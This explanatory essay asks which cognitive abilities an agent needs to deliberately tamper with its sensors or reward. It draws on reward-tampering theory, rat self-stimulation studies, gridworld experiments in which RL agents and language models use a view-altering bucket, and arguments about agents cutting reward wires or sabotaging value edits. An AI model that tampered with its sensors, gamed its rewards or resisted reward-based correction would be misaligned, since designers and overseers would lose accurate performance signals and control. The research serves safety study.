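# Which cognitive abilities an agent needs before it can deliberately tamper with its own sensors

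## What sensor tampering is, and what would count as a prerequisite for it

Sensor tampering means changing what a sensor reports without making the corresponding change in the world. For example, an office worker who finds the room stuffy but has a locked thermostat can hold a lighter under it. The reading rises and the air conditioning starts, although the room is cooler than the display shows.

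French police began investigating a possible real case of sensor tampering in April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), an anonymous trader on the betting site Polymarket bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit on April 15. The trader made $21,398 when a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike that no other weather station in the area did. Online forum users suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but at the time of the report the police had not established what happened.

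A thermostat with a lighter held under it still works correctly, since the air around it really is hot, but its reading no longer tracks the temperature of the room. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about cameras. A camera still shows what is in front of it when someone puts a photograph there. They therefore define tampering by the relationship between the readings and the features of the world that matter to the task. Some variation in that relationship is normal (a robot that turns its head gets a different image), so an agent tampers only when it pushes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended. Whether an act counts as tampering thus depends on what the sensor is for.

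### From the world to the reward

Most of the theory of tampering comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In Everitt and colleagues' running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area.

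That formula looks as if it read the world directly. In a physical system several links lie in between:

state of the world → sensor → reward function → reward → learning

The sensor turns the state of the world into a reading. The reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, turns the reading into a number, which the learning step uses to change the policy. If S is the state, o the sensor and r the reward function, the reward is r(o(S)). The designer hopes that the agent will raise this number by improving S, but the agent can also raise it by changing o or r, or by overwriting the number itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) shows these possibilities as arrows on a causal graph, each running from the agent's action to a part of the chain. For a robot whose job is to clean a room, the possibilities are as follows.

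| Where the agent intervenes | What the robot does | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Removes the dirt | The intended task |
| Sensor | Covers its camera | Sensor tampering |
| Reward function | Rewrites the program so that every room gets full marks | Reward tampering |
| Reward | Overwrites the place in memory that holds the score | Reward tampering |

Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward, and one way to do this is to falsify the input to that process. Covering a camera is therefore both sensor tampering and reward tampering if the reward depends on the camera. Everitt and colleagues base their analysis on the distinction between tampering with the input and tampering with the reward function, and they give a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear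 to be at the destination, and stops driving. In the second, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

Whether an agent gains from false readings depends on how the agent, its sensors and its reward function are connected. Majha and colleagues point out that if the reward came straight from the state of the world, no causal path would lead from the readings to the reward, and the agent would gain nothing by corrupting them. Real reward functions have no such direct access. Tampering can also reduce later reward, because an agent that covers the only camera blinds itself and may need to see to earn anything afterward. Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors.

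For a program that works on software, the "sensor" may be a set of automatic tests or a log of results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists disabled checks, leaked answers and falsified intermediate metrics among the ways such agents have cheated. An agent can also get an undeserved score without tampering. Majha and colleagues describe a program for a boat-racing game that circled one spot to collect a stray reward instead of heading for the finish line, but did not alter the scoring system. Reward hacking is the wider term for getting a high score in any way the designer did not intend, with or without tampering, though usage varies. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting existing flaws and contrasts it with tampering, whereas Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one way of gaming the reward. Older papers often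 use the term "wireheading", after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

### Learned and deliberate tampering

Suppose a household robot earns reward whenever the thermostat reads 22 °C. One day it accidentally knocks a lamp against the thermostat and the reward arrives. After a few repetitions, the robot moves the lamp there every morning. In learned tampering like this, the robot repeats the act because reward followed it, without representing why it works. In deliberate tampering, the agent chooses the act because it represents that the act will change the reading or the reward. The movement might look the same to an onlooker in both cases.

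Some authors include deliberateness in their definitions or assumptions. *AI Deception* describes reward tampering as "deliberate alteration" of oversight mechanisms. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) explicitly assume that the reward signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. This assumption is convenient for their proofs, but it doesn't hold for the robot with the lamp.

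Success on the first try is one sign that tampering is deliberate rather than learned. Learned tampering requires an earlier reward, so an agent that defeats a device at the first encounter did not learn the trick on that device. A single movement could succeed by luck, but a sequence of several steps, each useless without the next, is much harder to produce by chance. First-try success is weaker evidence in language models, because their training text contains many descriptions of people fooling instruments.

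Transfer to a new device is further evidence. A robot that has only learned to move a lamp toward a white box may well do the same with a similar white box. If it instead encounters a light sensor and covers it with a cloth, the movement is new but serves the same function, which suggests that the robot represents what the movement is for. The closest thing to theoretical support is a result by Richens and Everitt, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) relies on. It shows that one can infer a correct causal model of an environment from the behavior of an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in it.

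The third sign is that the agent stops when the act no longer affects the reading. Animal psychology already has methods for testing this. *Hierarchical Action Control* explains that researchers define an action as goal-directed if it responds to changes in both its causal link to the outcome and the outcome's value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual experiments. To test the causal link, an experimenter teaches an animal to press a lever for food, then delivers the food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal presses less. To test the value, the experimenter lets the animal eat its fill of one of two foods, then checks whether it still works for that food. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, experimenters typically run the final test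 without rewards and count an animal as goal-directed if it quickly drops the useless response and as habitual if it continues.

How quickly the robot stops using the lamp also helps show whether its tampering was deliberate. If someone disconnects the thermostat in front of the robot, even a purely learned routine will fade after enough mornings without reward. Leaving the lamp alone on the first morning is stronger evidence that the tampering was deliberate.

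Ward and colleagues turn the same idea into a formal definition of intention. Informally, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. A program trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route. By the same reasoning, a deliberate tamperer would put the lighter away if the reading were certain to be high anyway.

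None of this gives a clear answer in every case. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experimenter does not reduce the value of the outcome enough, goal-directed actions look like habits, so an agent that carries on may still be acting deliberately. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* notes that goal-directed actions can also become habits with long practice. Tampering that began as a plan could later continue without one, so the earliest instances are the most informative. With language models, the intervention itself can mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading of this result is that GPT-4 had intended to teach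 the user. One alternative explanation Ward and colleagues offer is that the extra sentence changed what the model took the text to be about. Telling a model that its score is already safe could have similar side effects.

### What "prerequisite" means

A prerequisite for a kind of tampering is an ability an agent must have for that kind to occur. Prerequisites have to be identified separately for each kind, because covering a lens and rewriting a reward program may well require different abilities, and learned tampering may require hardly any.

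An ability can be necessary for deliberate tampering without being sufficient. Almost every adult could hold a lighter under a thermostat, but very few do. If even one agent tampers deliberately while lacking some ability, that ability is not a prerequisite. Agents that have the ability but leave their sensors alone are not evidence either way, because tampering also depends on inclination and circumstance. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents do honest work across ten categories of task, reports that earlier models differed both in finding opportunities to cheat and in acting on them. In the analysis by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event (it can use the event as a means) if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. Designers can try to remove that incentive whatever the agent's abilities.

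The order in which abilities develop is a poor guide to which ones are necessary. Most babies crawl before they talk, but some never crawl and still learn to talk. Even if human infants always acquire one ability before another, the later ability may or may not depend on the earlier one. A machine that learns from text need not follow the human order. To show that an ability is a prerequisite for sensor tampering, we therefore have to argue that no agent could plan the tampering without it, even by using another ability in its place.

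Hardly anyone has written about which abilities an agent needs before it can deliberately tamper with its sensors. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program. A "moderately intelligent" agent tries to win, while a "sufficiently intelligent" one realizes that it can modify its sensors to report a win. They do not say what separates the two. Everitt and colleagues explicitly decline to say what type of agent could exploit the opportunities they identify. They write that it may take advanced causal reasoning, or that there may be other ways, since "competence often precedes comprehension". In simulations by Majha and colleagues, agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, while those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. These results give some evidence of how much planning is enough, but none of what else the agent must understand. Cohen,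 Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that it should pursue the reward itself, because no observation could refute that reading. A follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, identifies six assumptions behind the paper's case for catastrophe. These are the closest thing to a list of preconditions, but they concern a "sufficiently advanced" agent and do not establish the minimum abilities needed for tampering.

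An answer has to draw on several fields, including animal learning, infant development, robotics and the study of language models. The natural candidates include object permanence, means-end reasoning and an understanding of one's own perception. Object permanence means treating objects as continuing to exist when nothing is sensing them. It seems necessary because an agent that treats dirt as gone when its camera goes dark cannot tell hiding the dirt from removing it. Means-end reasoning is choosing an act because it affects something else that leads to the goal. It seems necessary because holding a lighter to a thermostat helps a stuffy room only through its effect on the thermostat. Understanding one's own perception means knowing that what one perceives depends on a channel that something can block or alter. Without this understanding, an agent would have no reason to expect that covering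 a lens would change what it sees.

The last candidate is a self-model, a representation of its own body, states or workings that an agent can use in planning. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant contrast someone playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and never has to think about himself, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same alterable parts. If the agent's parts include its sensor and reward program, a plan to alter them seems to require some representation of itself. But a person who holds a lighter to an office thermostat is tampering with a sensor outside their own body, so not every kind of tampering obviously needs a self-model.

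## Tampering learned by reinforcement alone: rats with electrodes and a simulated gardener with a bucket

An agent needs very little cognitive ability to learn tampering from reward alone. In the oldest well-known example, rats pressed a lever that sent electric current into their own brains. The experimenters had built the device, so the rats only had to discover that pressing the lever was rewarding. This was reward tampering but not sensor tampering, because the current acted on the reward itself and the rats still saw and smelled their box as it was. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) directly compares the lever to the "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets a reinforcement learning agent raise its reward by altering what it observes.

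### The lever and the electrode

The psychologist James Olds and the graduate student Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal. Olds was new to brain surgery and missed the midbrain region he was aiming for, so the electrode ended up much farther forward, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). He put the rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to where it had received the last one, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Milner then built a box with a lever, so that a rat could turn on the current itself.

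For the experiment they published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner used 15 rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. On each test day, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results by site, including these:

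| Electrode site | Rats | Time spent responding, current on | Time spent responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, gave the most consistent results. All the rats had the same kind of box and lever, so the differences between sites suggest that the current itself drove the pressing. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed the lever only when the current was off, presumably because the stimulation was unpleasant. The figures are rough because there were so few rats per site. Of the two with electrodes in the tegmentum, one responded 2 percent of the time and the other 77 percent.

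A later paper by Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes how a rat learned to stimulate itself. In this version of the box, a rat would step on the pedal when it looked out of the only opening. With no current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, they pressed it 200 or more times in the first hour, and at the most effective brain sites they reached 7,000 presses an hour, or almost two a second. After its first shock at one of these sites, a rat sniffed in all the corners and handled whatever was in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. After the second or third press, it stopped wandering and pressed steadily. The whole process took a minute or two.

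More recent work with mice separates the effect of the reward from a general liking for levers. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, eight mice had two levers, only one of which could trigger light pulses that activated dopamine cells. The researchers left the pulses off for the first two sessions, and the mice rarely pressed either lever. Once the pulses were on, the mice pressed the active lever more and more over the next few sessions and clearly favored it over the other.

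To learn to press the pedal, the rat had to tell it from the rest of the box, and its tendency to press had to grow when stimulation followed. It did not need to know that it had a brain, that a wire led into its brain, or that the stimulated cells normally respond to food and sex, as Olds suspected they did.

The rats may have known a little more than this minimum. To test whether they sought the stimulation or pressed only out of some compulsion that a small box produced, Olds had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. Since they had not yet been stimulated on those days, they seem to have been heading for something they expected. In a 1956 account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds describes turning off the current after his first lever-pressing rat had been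 stimulating itself for half an hour. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. That looks goal-directed, but the rat had received no stimulation from any of those presses, so ordinary unlearning could explain why it stopped.

Even if the rat pressed because it expected the jolt, that would not show that it understood what it was tampering with. A rat can want the sensation without representing it as a signal that normally tracks something else, and all of these experiments can be explained without assuming that it did. The signal had certainly stopped tracking what it normally tracks, though. In another test from the 1956 account, Olds deprived a rat of food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat learned to go to a point halfway down the right arm, where it received stimulation, and it never went on to the food.

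### A patient who altered her stimulator

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had a stimulating electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and set the strength of the current with a dial. According to a passage from the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she came to use the device compulsively. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She also frequently tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

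Turning the dial would not by itself prove much about what she understood. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows records from two rats that had a pair of levers. Both levers delivered a pulse, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. By switching between them, each rat kept its current within a fairly narrow range for hours. An animal can learn to regulate the strength of its own stimulation without knowing what the levers do inside the apparatus.

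The tampering is better evidence, since the case report describes it as an effort to raise the amplitude. She may have found out by trial and error which alterations worked, but she evidently knew that the device controlled what she felt. Her pleas are stronger evidence still, because they show that she could predict her own behavior with the stimulator within reach and knew that losing access would stop her. By the definition used here, her tampering was deliberate. The contrast with the rats is partly a matter of what an observer can find out, however, since a rat that understood just as much could not have asked anyone to take away the lever.

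### The gardener and the bucket

It is much easier to know what an agent started with when it is a computer program. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test environments built at the AI company DeepMind, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent occupies one cell and can move left, right, up or down. In the tomato-watering environment, it is a gardener that waters plants by walking onto their cells. At every time step, each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out, so the gardener has to keep moving to do the job well.

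One cell contains a bucket. When the gardener steps into that cell, every plant looks watered, although none has changed. The gardener's reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. Leike and colleagues also compute a performance score, which the gardener never sees, by counting the plants that really are watered. The two counts agree as long as the gardener stays out of the bucket's cell. Standing there is a very pure case of sensor tampering, because it gives the highest possible reward while the garden dries out.

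Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for one million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was unstable. Both programs learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes, which earned a high reward but scored poorly on true performance.

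How this happens is easiest to see with Q-learning, the method on which Rainbow builds. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a after observation o. After each move it corrects the estimate:

new Q(o, a) = old Q(o, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(o′) − old Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and best Q(o′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward. In this example, α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, and the garden has ten plants, six of which look watered. All estimates start at zero.

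1. The gardener happens to stand next to the bucket and, moving at random, steps in. All ten plants now look watered, so r = 10, and the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 1.
2. On another occasion it stands in the same place and steps away. Six plants look watered, and the estimate for stepping away rises to 0.6. From now on the gardener favors the bucket whenever it is next to it.
3. Later it is two cells from the bucket. A move to the neighboring cell brings a reward of 6 plus the promise of the next step, so the estimate becomes 0.1 × (6 + 0.99 × 1), or about 0.70. A move to some other cell, where the best estimate is 0.6, yields only about 0.66.

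The preference thus spreads backward from the bucket, one cell at a time, until the gardener heads there from anywhere in the garden. The formula uses only what the agent observed, what it did, the reward it got and what it observed next, so it doesn't represent whether the soil is wet or why the picture changed. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket only alters its view, and is not an ingenious solution like turning on a sprinkler. Dry plants coming back into view when the gardener leaves the bucket are a clue, but their only effect on a Q-learner is to lower its estimate of the value of leaving.

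A2C adjusts its choice of actions more directly, but it too learns from observations and rewards. Both programs used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, which Leike and colleagues describe as memoryless. Such a network probably could not keep track of plants that no longer look dry in its observations, and neither program planned ahead with a model of the garden. The gardener is therefore strong evidence that learned tampering does not require object permanence, means-end reasoning, an understanding of one's own perception or a self-model.

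Human judges do not necessarily prevent this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example in which a simulated gripper was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, where it looked to the human observer as if it was holding the ball. The effect was like that of a photograph in front of a camera lens, though it did not alter a camera. The gripper needed no concept of an observer or a line of sight. Some of the many positions it tried happened to look like a successful grasp, and the judge's approval made those more frequent. Rogero writes that simple programs of this kind found their exploits "more or less by accident".

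### Language models in the same garden

A2C and Rainbow began with no knowledge. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into the same environments, with the grid written out in text symbols. They tested four models without training them on the task. At each step, the prompt gave the model the symbol that represented it, the current grid, its last four observations and actions, and the four possible moves. The researchers left out the goal and the reward, partly so that models would not recognize a well-known test and imitate safe behavior. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five random starting points.

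These were the average scores in the tomato garden:

| Model | Observed reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Only the bucket can make the observed and true scores differ, so the first three models must have spent time in it. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had identical scores from all five starting points and apparently stayed out. Its true performance was still poor compared with the highest achievable, which Çağatan and Zhao put at about 15. The more a model's observed reward exceeded its true performance, the fewer plants it kept watered, probably because it wasn't watering while it was in the bucket.

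Çağatan and Zhao write only that the gap between GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct is consistent with exploiting the observation channel. This does not establish that GPT-5-mini cheated or that Qwen3-235B-Instruct behaved honestly. The prompts did not mention a reward, and the history contained only observations and actions, so no model had access to the score it was supposedly inflating. A model might walk into the bucket while exploring, or because it took the bucket for a source of water, a sensible guess in a garden. When every plant then appeared as "watered", it might conclude that it had completed the task.

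GPT-5-mini's score is also low for an agent determined to tamper. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward is about 55, based on the original environments, where episodes could last 100 steps. Halving that to allow for the shorter episodes still gives twice GPT-5-mini's score. An agent that wanted every plant to look watered, and knew what the bucket did, would have gone straight to the bucket and stayed there.

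Another environment in the set contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the designers want an agent that does not try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent but misleading safety score there. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect, and after being shut down had concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Such a misunderstanding could presumably produce a bad score too.

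Çağatan and Zhao tested whether missing instructions explained the models' failures, using a grid version of the boat race in which an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth on one tile. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its true performance rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without any instructions, so they conclude that unclear prompts are not the main problem. However, the instruction still improved Qwen3-235B-Instruct's performance a lot, and the boat race involves no tampering. Finding out why GPT-5-mini went to the bucket in the garden would require telling it the goal, or changing the bucket so that it no longer affects the view, and seeing whether it still goes there.

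They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO, a method that has a model attempt the same starting situation several times and strengthens the choices behind the better attempts. This training covered four other environments and not the tomato garden, so the results bear on reward hacking in general. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom. Afterward, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 in the boat race with a true performance near 0, because they had learned to step back and forth. In another environment, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, although the designers want the agent to avoid it always. There the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a true performance of about 25. Training had created a gap between observed reward and true performance where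 there had been little or none, and longer histories, prompts that encouraged exploration and a finer-grained way of assigning credit to single steps did not remove it.

### How long a trick blind search can find

Reinforcement can only strengthen what an agent has already done, which limits tampering by agents that understand nothing. Suppose tampering takes k exact steps, with four choices at each step, only one of them right, and no reward before the end. An agent that chooses at random completes the sequence with probability (1/4)^k, or on average once in 4^k tries. That is 1 in 16 for two steps, 1 in 1,024 for five, 1 in 1,048,576 for ten, and about one in a trillion for twenty.

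Leike and colleagues trained their agents for a million steps, which is enough for 100,000 attempts at a ten-step trick. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 9 percent. For a twenty-step trick, the chance is about 1 in 22 million. More training helps little, because each step added to the trick requires four times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Having more actions to choose from makes success even less likely. With a thousand options at each step, a two-step trick takes a million tries on average.

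A single success may not be enough either. In the worked example above, the gardener's first visit to the bucket changed only its estimate for the final move, and it needed further visits to update its estimates for the earlier moves. Rainbow learns more from one lucky event because it stores its latest 10,000 moves and learns from them repeatedly. But after 10,000 more moves, the store no longer contains the event unless it has happened again.

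The rats and the gardener were far from this limit. The rat only had to press a pedal once, and it stepped on that pedal 25 times in the first hour anyway. The gardener may have had to cross several cells, but any route to the bucket would do, and a wrong turn did it almost no harm. An agent that wanders around a grid of fewer than a hundred cells will soon come across most of them. Even so, Leike and colleagues note that random moves are an inefficient way to explore a grid, and that the programs needed quite a bit of tuning to earn high rewards.

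The formula assumes that the agent gets no reward until the last step. If each correct step earns some reward, the agent can learn the steps one at a time, at about four tries each. A ten-step trick then takes around 40 tries instead of a million. Olds did this with the first rat, before he had a lever. To move it from one corner of a box to another, he gave it a small shock for every step in the right direction, and it arrived within five minutes. Some sensors guide the agent this way unintentionally. If a household robot's reward rises with every degree on the thermostat, the robot gets a little more reward each time it happens to move a lamp closer to the thermostat, so it never has to find the final position by luck.

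The other assumption is that the agent starts out choosing at random. If it picks the right action half the time at each step, it completes a ten-step trick once in 1,024 tries on average. If it picks the right action nine times out of ten, it succeeds in about a third of its tries. Language models can start out that accurate because of their training text, but knowledge can also narrow the search. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures of their trained models to "initial competence", meaning that the models could read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they never came across the behavior the designers wanted. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed this.

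Rogero reports that exploits by language models in 2026 involve more steps than earlier ones, and that many look deliberate and premeditated. When a model edits the code that computes its score, for example, the sequence of commands is usually far too long to find by blind search. The model may have worked out in advance what the edit would do, but it may also have learned the steps one by one from intermediate rewards or reproduced a sequence from its training text.

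## Tampering by foresight: the thought experiment of the button and the wire

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions could work out how to tamper with its sensors without ever having tried it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and one of his readers argued about whether such an agent would also want to. Their exchange is in the comments on Byrnes's post *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers who expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to give such agents safe motives.

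### The video, the button and the wire

Suppose an agent receives reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall, which is wired to the circuit that delivers the reward. The commenter describes how agents of increasing intelligence would respond. A very dumb agent enjoys videos of the button being pressed, because it can't tell them from the real thing. A smarter agent cares about the actual button. A slightly smarter one realizes that a wire behind the button leads to its own reward circuit. The commenter calls this "awfully delicate" because designers want an agent clever enough to be useful, but if they overshoot slightly, it will try to tamper with the wire.

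Byrnes replies that this misdescribes how such an agent chooses. The agent judges a plan in advance with its value function, a learned estimate of how good the plan is. The reward function gives a reward only after something has happened. Rewards adjust the estimate, much as they did for the gardener in the tomato garden, but a plan the agent has never carried out has not yet produced any. An agent that considers cutting into the wall therefore judges the idea by values it acquired from button presses. By those values the plan is terrible, because it would destroy the thing the agent cares about most and also make the agent stop caring about that thing.

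On this view, the agent can understand the wiring perfectly and still leave it alone. Byrnes imagines the agent keeping a drawer of similar buttons in its basement and wiring them up for its own projects. The agent is not making a factual mistake, because its preference for the button is not a belief about the facts.

Byrnes's main evidence comes from people. Many refuse a highly addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because they don't want to become addicted. Some go further and change what they will find rewarding, as when a person with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. The commenter had also asked about a mathematician who is offered a drug that creates the feeling of having solved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes thinks the mathematician would refuse both a false memory of solving it and a cocaine-like glow, but would accept a pill that led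 to a real discovery about another important problem and real admiration for it.

Byrnes assumes that the agent keeps learning as it acts, so a taste for videos would fade. Each time the agent watches a video and receives no reward, it lowers its estimate of the video's value. If it initially values the video at 10 and corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value falls below 5 after seven viewings. Pressing the real button brings exactly the reward the agent expected, so no similar correction shifts its interest from the button to the wire.

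Byrnes's earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains this with the example of candy. A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, then later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. If the child already expects a reward of 5 from candy and gets 5, the prediction error is 5 − 5 = 0, so the new knowledge does not create a new desire. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" because the first idea that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit for it.

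He leaves open the possibility that agents will want reward for its own sake. The essay distinguishes a weak drive, in which an agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He considers the weak drive more likely, because food, friendship and other things also get credit for reward. He also agrees that shorting the wire even once is dangerous, because the resulting reward will update the agent's values and make it want to do it again, much as the first few presses of the pedal did for the rats.

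The commenter still finds the arrangement brittle. People may be reluctant to stimulate their own reward circuits because of evolution, and an artificial agent that learned only from its own rewards would not inherit that reluctance. The arrangement could be fragile for other reasons too. Under "finders keepers", the agent keeps valuing the button only if it learns to do so before it has an equally good idea of the wire, so an agent that knows about both from the beginning might come to value either. And if the wire accidentally came loose and pressing the button brought no reward, the agent would have an error to learn from and might learn to care about the connection. But in both cases its values would change because of its history of rewards, and understanding the wire would not be enough to change them.

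Byrnes's argument also allows for tampering. He expects an agent that wants the button pressed to seize control of it if it can. If the designers meant a person to press the button as a reward for good work, seizing it is already reward tampering. An agent might also tamper with the wire to protect its present values. The earlier essay predicts that an agent that understands how rewards edit its desires will, by default, try to sabotage the editing. It could do so by cutting the wire to stop the rewards.

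### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) separates ability from motive more clearly by comparing agents with the same abilities. Ring and Orseau base their agents on AIXI, a mathematically idealized agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

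The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a small program, d, to the box. The environment produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o) instead. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any program. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists. They consider four agents that differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

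The reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get the full reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

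P > 1 / (2 − r).

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it needs to be at most two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when it has seen a particular sequence of observations, and the value of success halves with each step taken. The agent can have the box produce the sequence directly. If the real task takes ten steps and faking the sequence takes three, the box is worth using once the probability that this works exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128.

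The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something predictable and shuts out the real environment, where surprises would lower its score.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns little from a box that returns what the agent told it to return, so it does not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

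All four agents can plan equally well and operate the box, but only three use it constantly. The difference is whether observations that the agent has faked would satisfy its goal. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker show that an agent can have an incentive to tamper even without a reward signal. The knowledge-seeker's goal also depends on its observations, but it does not favor tampering.

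Ring and Orseau show that some agents would not tamper even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of the box. Because they give their agents these abilities from the start, their result does not establish the minimum an agent needs in order to tamper.

### Four plans for a dirty room

Hibbard proposes to avoid the delusion box by defining an agent's utility, its measure of how good an outcome is, in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. He uses himself as an example: his model predicts that becoming a methamphetamine addict would make him stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and he cares about those things now, so he chooses not to become one.

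The difference is easy to see with a cleaning robot. Its camera rates the room from 0 to 10, and a program pays out the rating as reward. The room is currently at 2. The robot is considering four plans and correctly predicts what each would do:

| Plan | Actual cleanliness | Camera reading | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean the room | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph of a spotless room | 2 | 10 | 10 |
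| Rewrite the reward program to pay 100 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

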